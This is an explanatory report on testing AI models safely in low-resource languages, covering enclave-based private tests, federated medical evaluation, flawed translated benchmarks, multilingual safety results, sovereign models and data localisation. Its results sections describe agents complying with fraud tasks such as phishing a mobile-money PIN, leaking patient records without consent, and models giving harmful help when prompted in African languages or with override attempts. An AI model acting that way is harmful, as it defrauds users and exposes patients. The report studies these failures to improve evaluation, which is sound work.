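On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's private model on someone else's private questions. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used questions held in reserve for the AILuminate safety benchmark. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, which try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the model's parameters,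 and Google could not see the questions or the replies.

AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies themselves. Dholuo speakers could do the same, so a community using an enclave doesn't have to rely on an automated judge. Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works, not that the model is safe. The pilot still went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

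The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. A community that distrusts Google could ask to run the test on another company's cloud, but then Google would have to put its model on a rival's machines.

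Chips can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several attacks that researchers have found against enclaves. A community can refuse to use a chip with a known flaw, though this does not recover questions that have already leaked through it.

With the right equipment, the extra computing is under 5%, according to Trask and colleagues, who cite NVIDIA, the maker of the graphics processor they used. They found that the main burden was legal agreements and code review, which a university in Kisumu may find harder to arrange than processor time. The pilot needed only one processor, but the largest models need many, and connecting enclaves across them is still future work.

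Older equipment is much slower. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Meta model in an enclave without a graphics processor. It handled 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary graphics processor handled 202 a second at 12 cents per 100,000. If each of 400 questions and its answer took 300 tokens, the test would take 18 hours and cost about $7. Most evaluators could accept that, but compression was a bigger drawback. The model had to be compressed to fit in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Evaluators who compress a model to fit an enclave are therefore testing a slightly different model from the one people use.

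A Kenyan hospital that used an enclave abroad would probably still be exporting its patients' records, even if nobody there could read them. It could avoid this by using an enclave in Kenya. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, has tested software that enforces a data owner's conditions of use inside an enclave, in the cloud or on the owner's premises.

### Taking the model to the data

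When a developer has published its model, the simplest method is to download it and run the test locally, so that the developer never learns the questions. The evaluators need a suitable processor and should disconnect the machine from the internet if they did not write all the software on it. One processor was enough for the speech tests at Microsoft's Nairobi laboratory, so many universities could use this method. It is less useful to a community whose main worry is a closed commercial chatbot, since the company may refuse to lend a copy.

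Federated evaluation runs the same test locally at each place that holds data and shares only the results. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform of this kind for medical models. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) explains that a benchmark's organisers package the scoring software and the steps for preparing the data, and an administrator approves the package. Staff at each hospital then run it on their own patients' records.

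The best-documented example is a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, described in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025). The competition tested 41 models on scans from 32 institutions on six continents. The paper's co-authors include doctors from hospitals in Ibadan, Kano and Ile-Ife. The best model did well at most institutions, with a median overlap above 0.9 with the experts' outlines (1 is a perfect match). It did noticeably worse at some institutions, and it failed on individual cases even at institutions that had supplied some of its training data. Performance varied much less between the top models than between institutions, so a hospital would have learned more from testing any top model on its own patients than from knowing which model won overall.

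Setting up the competition's software took several weeks, mostly because the organisers had to solve each hospital's problems by email and video call. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and several reported that their graphics processors were incompatible. Computing time was a smaller problem, since one processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours, or about two hours per model.

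Keeping data at each site also hides mistakes in it. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share their test scans, and an organiser found major errors in the experts' outlines for 125 of 1,201 patients, about 10%. Nobody outside the remaining institutions could check their data. Zenk and colleagues sorted the patients by how much a good model disagreed with the expert's outline, and the fifth with the most disagreement contained more than half of the errors. A hospital could do this sorting itself and recheck those patients first, without sending anything out.

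A second tumour study had 51 institutions registered on MedPerf by August 2024, according to MLCommons. In August 2026 MedPerf began to run in Google's enclaves, so that hospitals cannot copy the model and developers cannot see the scans. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model in the tumour work was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. An average could hide this gap. If 900 patients came from the first institution and 100 from the second, the combined accuracy would be 91.8%. Results should therefore be reported separately for each site, except where a site has so few patients that a score might reveal something about one of them.

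Hospitals also need a reason to keep taking part. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "South-South Data Commons" for medical data in poorer countries. The institutions closest to the patients would control consent and access, accredited outside laboratories would test models on the data, and everyone would grade datasets on the same scale. Buyers would pay developers partly according to the test results. England's health service already has an award that pays its last instalment only if a model meets accuracy and fairness targets on a national collection of chest scans.

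That payment rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it gives developers a reason to accept a test they don't control. But nobody has built the commons. The Indian project behind the proposal publicly released 1,000 images of mouth lesions on non-commercial terms, and users downloaded the dataset 738 times within a month of it appearing on the national AI platform. Because the images are public, they can no longer serve as a hidden test, though they may be excellent for training.

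### When the questions themselves are wrong

A team could keep its test secret and still learn little from it if the items are flawed. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tests of how well language models handle Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read random samples from each test and marked each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

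The worst tests were those that software had translated from English and nobody had checked. In the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the reviewers found no valid items. Fewer than 10% of the items they read from MMLU, a general knowledge test, were valid. Two groups had used the same language model to translate a set of American school science questions, and 55% of items were valid in one version but only 20% in the other. One published question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In another, the software had given Louis Pasteur an Icelandic surname, making the question about his work nonsensical.

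WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted for Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample. Human involvement did not guarantee quality, though. The paper on Belebele, a reading test, reports using only fluent translators, but one answer option translated the country Turkey as the bird. Another test treated sentences from parliamentary speeches as correct Icelandic. Its developers apparently did not know that the transcripts include notes such as "Speaker rings" in the middle of a sentence.

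A native speaker would have caught most of these errors at once. Native speakers who write test questions can also choose better ones. The science test includes a question about why Nevada gets so little rain, which is poorly suited to an Icelandic pupil and even less suited to a farmer near Homa Bay.

The study's reviewers knew which tests were machine-translated, their agreement was weak on three of the 12, and they did not measure how far the errors changed the ranking of models. The worst tests were so bad that these limits probably don't change the conclusion about them. Iceland is a rich country with a government programme for language technology, so languages with less funding and worse translation software probably have tests at least as flawed.

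Ingimundarson and colleagues call for tests that are written by native speakers, vetted by communities and audited for contamination. Keeping a test secret helps prevent contamination but makes vetting harder. The reviewers could find the 399 repetitions because the test was public, and the question might still be there if the test had been kept secret.

### Checking a hidden test

When a test is hidden, outsiders have to trust its owner. The owner might have made mistakes, picked questions that favour one company, or changed the questions after seeing the results. A developer with a bad score may reasonably want to see what its model got wrong.

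The owner of a private test can publish a sample of it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Outsiders can judge the style and difficulty from the public half, and they can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two halves. If a model gets 68% on 400 public items and 60% on 400 private ones of the same difficulty, the gap is eight points with a margin of error of 6.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This only works if the public items are a random sample, and an owner could be tempted to publish the best ones.

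The owner can also replace the questions regularly and publish the old ones. MLCommons (2026) reports that 26 benchmarks had a median score of 5 out of 100 for how well they last on BenchRisk, an independent system for rating benchmarks. AILuminate, which MLCommons designed with reserve prompts for this purpose, scored 75. A team with 400 Dholuo questions cannot replace them on that scale, but it could retire 50 a year and write 50 more.

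Publishing old questions is more convincing if the owner can prove that they were the ones used in the test. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave publish fingerprints of the test and the model next to the score. Anyone who later gets the questions can recompute the test's fingerprint and see whether it matches. A clinic could also use the model's fingerprint to check that its chatbot is the version that passed. But a matching test fingerprint only shows that nobody changed the test, and a bad test would match too.

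Someone independent has to read the questions to check their quality, but they don't need to read them all. If an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the questions in the test have errors. Finding an auditor is difficult in a small language because the few people qualified to check the test may have written it or may work for the company. Two groups that each write tests could audit each other's. The auditor could then publish the error rate and the method. This would follow the Canadian government's advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose enough for people to understand and trust the results.

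The reasonable level of secrecy depends on the subject. Questions about making weapons may be too dangerous to publish even after they are dropped from the test, so outsiders have to rely on auditors. Questions about mixing pesticide are harmless, so the team in Homa Bay could publish each year's set as soon as it had written the next.

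## Whether local data and local tests make models safer

A good secret test in Dholuo takes money and scarce annotators, so people who want one have to show that it would find problems. Supporters of local control often also claim that training on local data makes a model behave better, and that a model is safer when a local company or government owns it. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. A Dholuo test might catch a model recommending a dangerous pesticide dose, and training on more Dholuo recordings might prevent that error, but a Kenyan owner would make no difference unless it paid for the test or the recordings.

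The evidence is strongest for local tests. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes 2023 reports that models trained to refuse harmful requests in English might comply in languages with little data. Newer studies cover more languages, and several distinguish a model that agrees to help from one that has not understood the request.

### The joint tests, language by language

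Singapore ran the February 2025 joint test, and Kenya judged the Kiswahili answers. The institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English.

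English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the best other language beat it by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm, so a Kenyan clinic's choice of model could matter more than its choice of language. The Kenyan annotators also noticed failures that can be missed in a safety score. For example, when asked what to do after somebody hacks your online tax account, the model explained how to view past transactions.

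The July 2025 test gave agents 156 tasks in each language, and they did much worse. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open one. To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious tasks and complete innocent ones without causing harm. An agent could therefore fail by doing an innocent task badly, which happened on about 30% of the innocent tasks even in English.

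The last two columns show how often each of the two language models that served as judges disagreed with human annotators.

| Language | Larger agent passed | Smaller agent passed | Disagreement on fraud tasks | Disagreement on information leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 12% and 16% | 20% and 34% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 30% and 38% | 45% and 45% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 27% and 44% | 25% and 52% |
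| Korean | 40% | 20% | 9% and 16% | 25% and 28% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% | 34% and 45% | 52% and 65% |
| Telugu | about 32% | about 14% | 35–40% | slightly higher than for fraud |

These are the national teams' own counts. The English and Mandarin pass rates combine Australia's results for each type of task, and the Telugu rates come from Canada's estimate of the drop from English.

With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Chance could explain the larger agent's gap between English and Kiswahili, but not the 25-point gap for Telugu. The larger agent also did worse in Korean and Mandarin than in Kiswahili, so the amount of text available in a language is a poor predictor of how safely an agent will behave in it.

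Korea's annotators compared the same tasks in English and Korean. They found 50 cases that passed in English but failed in Korean, which English-only testing would have missed, and only nine that did the reverse.

Some of the Kiswahili failures would be serious in a clinic or a bank. The smaller agent refused none of the 29 tasks in which a user openly asked it to obtain or leak sensitive information, and the larger one refused about a fifth of them. The larger agent also shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them or whether the patients had consented.

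Kenya's ten fraud tasks exposed failures that translation alone would not have. In one task, a user asked the agent to pose as a phone company and trick a customer out of a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. Another task involved a fake sales agent and a mobile payment code, and both agents carried it out even in English. Someone who had never used mobile money would be unlikely to think of that task. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often such fraud would succeed, but they are enough to show developers which weaknesses to investigate.

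### When the judge is wrong

Seah and colleagues report that, besides Kiswahili, the July judges were least reliable in Telugu and Hindi. Australia's count suggests that the judges were at least as unreliable in Mandarin, but part of the high Mandarin rate comes from tasks that the human annotators could not assess. The joint figures exclude those tasks.

The February test used a different judge, and the order of the languages was different. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Kiswahili was at 5% or below. The contrast may be partly because annotators could see the judge's verdicts in February, which may have swayed them. The organisers hid the verdicts in July after complaints about this. Judging an agent's whole sequence of actions is also harder than judging a single answer.

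The errors mostly make models look safer than they are. In February the judge often accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In July the judges sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The February judge also made the opposite error when it recorded no refusal for a Kiswahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

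A safety filter, which screens prompts before the main model sees them, can look better than it is for a similar reason. Canada's team tried a small filter called Granite Guardian on the Telugu prompts and found it promising because it flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the information-leak prompts. But 50 of the 79 leak tasks started from an innocent request. If the 96.5% covers all 79, the filter was blocking nearly all the innocent requests too, which would have made the agent unusable for ordinary work.

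Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the July 2025 one, so results for newer models have to come from elsewhere.

### Newer models in African languages

The most useful step in *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) was to sort answers to harmful prompts into three groups instead of two: those that gave harmful help, those that refused, and those that missed the point, usually because the model had not understood the prompt. The table shows the results in English and the average across Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Kiswahili and Yoruba.

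| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Off target: English | Off target: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
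| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell by about 15 points, but harmful answers rose by less than two. Off-target answers replaced most of the lost refusals. This is less alarming than a large rise in harmful answers would be, but it is still a problem for people with urgent questions, because a model that misunderstands a harmful request will probably misunderstand a harmless one too.

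The best models now come close to their English results. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as often in the African languages as in English, and GPT-5.2 gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as the older GPT-4o. Smaller, cheaper models do much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help more than twice as often in the African languages as in English, and a clinic or start-up with little money is more likely to choose a model like this.

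The figures depend on an automated judge, GPT-4.1. Native speakers checked a sample and agreed with it 80% of the time in Kiswahili, 70% in Hausa, 66% in Chichewa, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges raised average agreement only from 65% to between 68% and 70%. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the drop in refusals is large and appears for most models.

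A model can also look safe because it works poorly in the language being tested. The untuned model in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but an automated judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. A buyer who saw only the refusal rate would have overestimated the model's safety.

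### Translated tests and local ones

A translated English test measures the effect of language, but not whether a model understands local dangers. To measure that separately, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers rewrite 100 harmful English prompts with African names, places and institutions. For example, a request for help with cheating in online exams became one about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams.

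All nine models with a published breakdown gave harmful answers more often to the rewritten prompts than to the originals, by about 11 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2, from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o. Both sets of prompts were in English, so local knowledge improved the test without a change of language.

Part of the rise may instead have occurred because the rewritten prompts were more detailed and some could pass for honest questions. A journalist, for example, might want to know how schools cheat. The benchmark also has 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch. In English, these drew still more harmful answers from all nine models, but the researchers had deliberately made the set harder by removing prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

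Local testers also find different problems in different languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers six models. In Nigerian Pidgin, cultural stereotyping was the category most likely to get past their safeguards, while in Yoruba the main problem was that the models did not understand the prompts. These problems need different fixes, and an average over "African languages" would hide the difference.

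*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested models as safety filters. Language models generated rules and sample conversations from questions by 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. Each filter had to label conversations as following or breaking the rules. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a filter misses violations or raises false alarms.

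| Filter | All in English | Conversation translated, rules in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |

The best filters handled African situations well in English, so most of their drop in accuracy comes from language rather than culture. Poor translation probably explains some of it. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, while software screened the rest. A team that uses one of the better filters could recover some accuracy by keeping its rules in English.

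*LSR* (2026) extends this kind of testing to Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, alongside Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. It used prompts phrased as a native speaker might phrase them, and found that refusals weakened consistently outside English. Testing by outsiders can also reveal failures in products that people already use. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, recalls that before Kenya's 2022 election, the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove found that Facebook had approved Swahili advertisements calling for ethnic violence. In March 2026 the mobile industry body GSMA and the African data science platform Zindi invited people to test models in African languages, with the results going into a reusable safety benchmark.

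### What training on local data does

Local data can prevent some errors directly. A speech recogniser trained on more Dholuo should make fewer mistakes when transcribing doses, and training on the African recordings in WAXAL considerably reduced error rates for other languages. It is less clear that local data teaches a chatbot when to refuse or how to answer safely.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. Its dataset covers ten African languages, with about 2,000 prompts in each, half harmful and half innocent. A language model wrote the scenarios and prompts, and native speakers then judged whether they were realistic, labelled them and corrected the translations. The subjects and the checking are therefore more local than the writing.

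One of their comparisons nearly isolates the effect of local training. It is between Qwen3.5 4B, a small general model, and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a model of the same size and family adapted to African languages. An automated judge scored both out of 100.

| | Qwen3.5 4B | AfriqueQwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of risk, African languages | 36.0 | 50.6 |
| Handling of risk, English | 78.0 | 70.0 |
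| Cultural understanding, African languages | 27.1 | 59.0 |
| Language quality, African languages | 16.4 | 39.7 |

Adaptation seems to have made the model safer in African languages, probably because it became more proficient in them, but somewhat less safe in English. A Kenyan service whose users switch between English and Kiswahili would need to test the model in both languages.

Training on explicit examples of safe behaviour also helped, but not reliably. When Azime and colleagues trained another small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their prompts and answers, its F1 score for telling harmful prompts from safe ones rose from 75.5 to 86.8 in the African languages. Similar training improved AfriqueQwen's answers, but when the examples also included labels for the type of harm, AfriqueQwen behaved worse, even in English. Developers cannot assume that a training method that worked on one model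 will work on another.

They also trained a filter with only 270 million parameters that competed with models up to 30 times its size. A hospital with one modest computer could run it. The training and test prompts came from the same process, though, so the filter may do less well on what real patients type.

Local adaptation has not closed the gap with the strongest general models. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 92.1% in the African languages across risk, culture and language quality, while the best African-adapted model averaged about 56%. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have biased the scores towards Luna, but probably not by 36 points. With only nine billion parameters, the African model was far cheaper to run. For a clinic that wanted only the safest answers available in October 2026, the foreign model would have been the better choice of the two.

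### Are nationally owned models safer?

Governments often say a national model knows the country better and can be trusted more. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The study used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and 15 native speakers rated longer answers.

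GPT-4o scored 15.87 points higher than HyperClovaX, a Korean model, on the Korean questions, and 26.87 points higher than Typhoon, a Thai model, on the Thai questions. The Thai comparison is lopsided because Typhoon has only eight billion parameters. Llama3-8B, the American model that Typhoon's developers started from, is a fairer comparison. It scored 47.1% on the Thai questions and Typhoon scored 45.8%, so the extra training had added no measurable local knowledge.

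China was the exception, with Alibaba's Qwen2 scoring 85.3% on the Chinese questions and GPT-4o 81.7%. A local model can therefore score higher when its owner is a very large company with plenty of text in the language, but these conditions don't hold for Dholuo.

The safety results were worse. Chae and colleagues used adversarial testing, which tries to get past a model's safeguards, and measured how often each model gave a harmful response. Llama3-8B did so in 15.6% of cases, and models from smaller domestic firms did so in 32.2% to 73.6%. Typhoon and a Nordic model, both built on Llama3-8B, gave harmful responses two to three times as often as Llama3-8B itself.

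The likely cause is fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Late in a model's training, companies usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. If another developer then trains it on Thai books and news, each step adjusts the parameters to predict Thai text better, and nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so its safeguards can weaken unintentionally. A developer can reduce the risk by including examples of good refusals in the new training data and repeating the safety tests afterwards.

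Fine-tuning cannot explain all the results, because the highest rate was nearly five times Llama's and must belong to a model not built on Llama. Smaller firms may also have spent less on safety. Neither explanation has much to do with nationality. Meta could have weakened Llama by giving it the same Thai training, and a Thai company with a larger safety team might have avoided the problem.

The study's evidence is also limited. Its models date from 2024, it included no African country, and its safety figures come from one test method, which applied 75 variations to only ten harmful requests. Newer results partly agree with it. AfriqueQwen's lower safety score in English fits the idea that adaptation can erode safeguards, but its higher score in African languages shows that adaptation can also help in languages the original model handled poorly.

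Defenders of domestic models reply that these models serve languages others neglect, and human ratings support them. Thai speakers rated Llama3-8B 1.0 out of 5 for fluency in question answering and Typhoon 3.0. Llama's stronger safeguards are of little use to a Thai speaker who cannot understand its answers. Te Hiku's Māori speech recogniser likewise shows that a community can build a useful tool for its own language, but transcription accuracy is not evidence of safety.

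Olofsson makes a different argument for local control, which is that adding a language to a model's training data does not give its speakers any say over what counts as the system working or what happens when it fails. That may be a good reason to share authority with them, even if doing so never changes a safety score. Local owners might also be quicker to withdraw a dangerous product or easier to sue. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar models under different owners after something went wrong, which Chae and colleagues did not set out to do.

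A health ministry that can afford only one of these measures should therefore start with a local test. It can run the test on a foreign chatbot, a national model and every update of either, and the results would show whether training on local data had helped. The test will protect patients only if a bad result can delay the purchase. Olofsson notes that even the EU's AI Act does not require a high-risk system to work equally well in all the languages of the people it serves.

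## How separate national rules can split oversight

If Kenya's health ministry tests a chatbot before buying it, health ministries in Uganda, Rwanda, Zambia and Ghana may want to run their own tests. Each country has its own laws, regulator and hospital records, so testing alone is easiest. But five small teams working separately may each have too little evidence to notice a dangerous fault. This risk depends largely on what information the teams share with one another.

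### The arithmetic of small tests

Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of medical questions. If a country tests it on *n* questions chosen at random, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is

$$P(\text{no failures})=(1-0.01)^n$$

For 200 questions this is 13%. Five countries that pool 1,000 comparable questions have a chance of about 0.004%.

If the five countries split the same 1,000 questions but did not share their results, at least one would almost certainly see a failure. However, there is a 51% chance that at least one would see none, and that country might buy the chatbot while its neighbours rejected it. The total number of questions is the same either way, so the benefit comes from sharing results.

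Here is one set of results that the five might get (the figures are invented):

| Country | Questions | Failures | Failure rate and 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 200 | 0 | 0% (0 to 1.8%) |
| Uganda | 200 | 3 | 1.5% (0.3 to 4.3%) |
| Rwanda | 200 | 2 | 1% (0.1 to 3.6%) |
| Zambia | 200 | 1 | 0.5% (0 to 2.8%) |
| Ghana | 200 | 4 | 2% (0.5 to 5.0%) |
| All five | 1,000 | 10 | 1% (0.5 to 1.8%) |

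Data localisation need not stop countries from pooling their evaluation results, because only the counts of questions and failures have to cross a border. The patients' notes and the model's answers can stay in the country where they are held, as in federated evaluation. A count such as "three failures in 200 questions" is not personal data unless the group is so small that the count identifies someone, so neither Rwanda's storage rule nor Kenya's transfer conditions should prevent a ministry from sending it.

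Pooling requires the countries to test the same version of the model, ask similar kinds of questions and agree on what counts as a failure. Suppose Kenya used an automated judge that missed four in ten dangerous answers. The model would appear to fail on 0.6% of questions, and Kenya's chance of recording no failures would rise from 13% to 30%.

A pooled average can also hide a fault in one language. If all ten failures had come from Uganda, the total would still be 1%. The countries can check for this with the same counts. Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the failures in each country and *x̄* for their average, which is 2 here:

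$$X^2=\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\bar x}$$

For the table, this comes to 5. If all five countries had the same true failure rate, the value would exceed about 9.5 only one time in twenty, so these results could easily be due to chance. The 9.5 threshold is rough because there are so few failures. Ten failures in Uganda and none elsewhere would give 40, and the countries should then stop quoting the average and find out what is wrong in Uganda.

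### Incompatible tests, repeated work and missing records

The small-sample problem follows from arithmetic. There is less to go on for the other ways in which separate rules might weaken oversight.

Some direct evidence shows that tests can be incompatible even when they look alike. In the Icelandic study, two machine translations of the same science questions had very different shares of valid items. Two countries that relied on such translations could get very different scores for the same chatbot. This evidence comes from researchers, though, and nobody has measured how often regulators' tests are incompatible.

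The case against duplicated work relies more on argument than on data. *A case for continental cooperation* (Wanjiku and Khaoma, 2024) points out that if countries do not coordinate the contracts they require for data transfers, a company needs different clauses for each one, but the paper does not measure the cost. In AI testing, people who can judge the answers are scarce. If Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda each repeated the Kiswahili part of the July 2025 joint test, their annotators would make 1,248 assessments of the same two agents instead of 312. Some repetition is useful because it shows how much annotators disagree, but most of that time would be more useful for a language that nobody has tested.

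Investigators may also be unable to get records held abroad, though the evidence for this comes from cybercrime. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) describes how a single fraud can involve a mobile-money provider, a bank and a telephone company, with equipment in several countries. Each holds part of the evidence, and criminals use the delay in collecting it to move money and erase their tracks. The records of an AI failure could be just as scattered. For example, a Tanzanian farmer might get a wrong pesticide dose from a service that a Kenyan company runs on a model in Virginia. A Kenyan storage law would make the company's records easier for Kenya's regulator to seize, but could make them harder for Tanzania's regulator to see.

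The claim that data rules drive developers away from small markets is plausible but so far only an argument. A company has to pay for a licence, a lawyer and perhaps a local server before it earns anything, and its revenue from a small country may never cover those expenses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how businesses had to stop mid-task when some advanced models they had built into their work abruptly became unavailable. But that paper is about export controls, so it shows how much a small economy could lose, not whether localisation rules would cause the loss. People might also keep using a chatbot whose developer had never opened an office in their country, which would leave their regulator with nobody local to question.

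### What localisation costs

*The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) reports that about 40 countries had nearly 100 data localisation measures by early 2023, and that these can raise a firm's data management costs by up to 55%. Both figures are second-hand. They match a 2023 paper from the OECD, which is funded by its mostly rich member countries. That paper catalogued the measures and drew on a questionnaire to businesses. Firms that dislike a rule have some reason to report a high cost, and 55% is the top of the range.

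Other researchers have tried to estimate the effect on trade or whole economies:

- In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, put existing and proposed rules into a simulation of the world economy. Its estimated losses ran from 0.1% of GDP in India to 1.7% in Vietnam. It did not include an African country.
- In 2021 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies, compared countries' economic results with a score for how restrictive their data rules were. It associated a one-point rise in the score with a 7% fall in gross trade output over five years. Countries with strict data rules may differ in other ways that also reduce trade.
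- In 2025 the OECD and the World Trade Organization, which governments also fund, simulated several futures. Global GDP fell by 4.5% if every country closed its borders to data. It also fell, by about 1%, if they all dropped their data transfer rules, because people then trusted digital services less. Free movement with safeguards did best.

The last result favours conditional transfer over either extreme, but it depends on what the modellers assumed about trust. None of these studies measured whether a regulator was more or less likely to catch a faulty AI system. They also deal with ordinary business data, which firms move constantly, whereas a developer may need to export a speech dataset only once. For AI oversight, it would be more useful to know the cost of running a closed model inside a country so that a hospital can test it there.

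The security evidence is weaker still. Wanjiku and Khaoma argue that storing everything in one place makes attacks harder to detect, because security software works best when it can monitor traffic from many countries. The cloud-computing paper adds that more data centres give attackers more targets. Both points are reasonable, but neither paper shows that countries with localisation rules suffer more breaches.

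Researchers have paid more attention to the costs of data laws than to their benefits. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that studies of the wider effects of the EU's data protection law mostly measure economics and competition, and seldom assess whether the law achieved its aims. Researchers can at least check where data goes. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) recorded which servers answered when people browsed popular websites, and found broad compliance with European rules, with exceptions. Some companies may have used nearby servers for speed rather than to comply. An African regulator could adapt this method to check websites, but it would not show where a company trains its models.

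### Localisation that no legislature chose

Data can end up staying in a country even if no law requires it. Suppose a university in Kisumu, Kenya, wants to combine its Dholuo recordings with those of a laboratory in Mwanza, Tanzania. Kenya's law allows the transfer if Tanzania protects data adequately. If Kenya's data commissioner has not ruled on whether it does, the university can write a contract with its own safeguards. To send its annotated recordings back, the laboratory then needs a second set of clauses that meets Tanzania's conditions. A cautious lawyer will advise both institutions not to share their recordings.

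Wanjiku and Khaoma call localisation of this kind an unforeseen result of countries' different ideas of adequate protection. The number of decisions required makes the problem worse. If 40 countries each assessed the other 39, they would need 1,560 decisions, and many would need updating whenever a country amended its law. With one common standard, 40 assessments would be enough.

Oversight can still be split when countries copy the same foreign law. Kenya and South Africa both follow the EU's conditional approach to data transfers, and *AI-enhanced cross-border data flows and economic sovereignty in Kenya and South Africa* (Genga, 2026) examines the expectation that this will bring market access and investors. Even if it does, two countries can both meet the EU's requirements without having decided whether to allow data transfers to each other.

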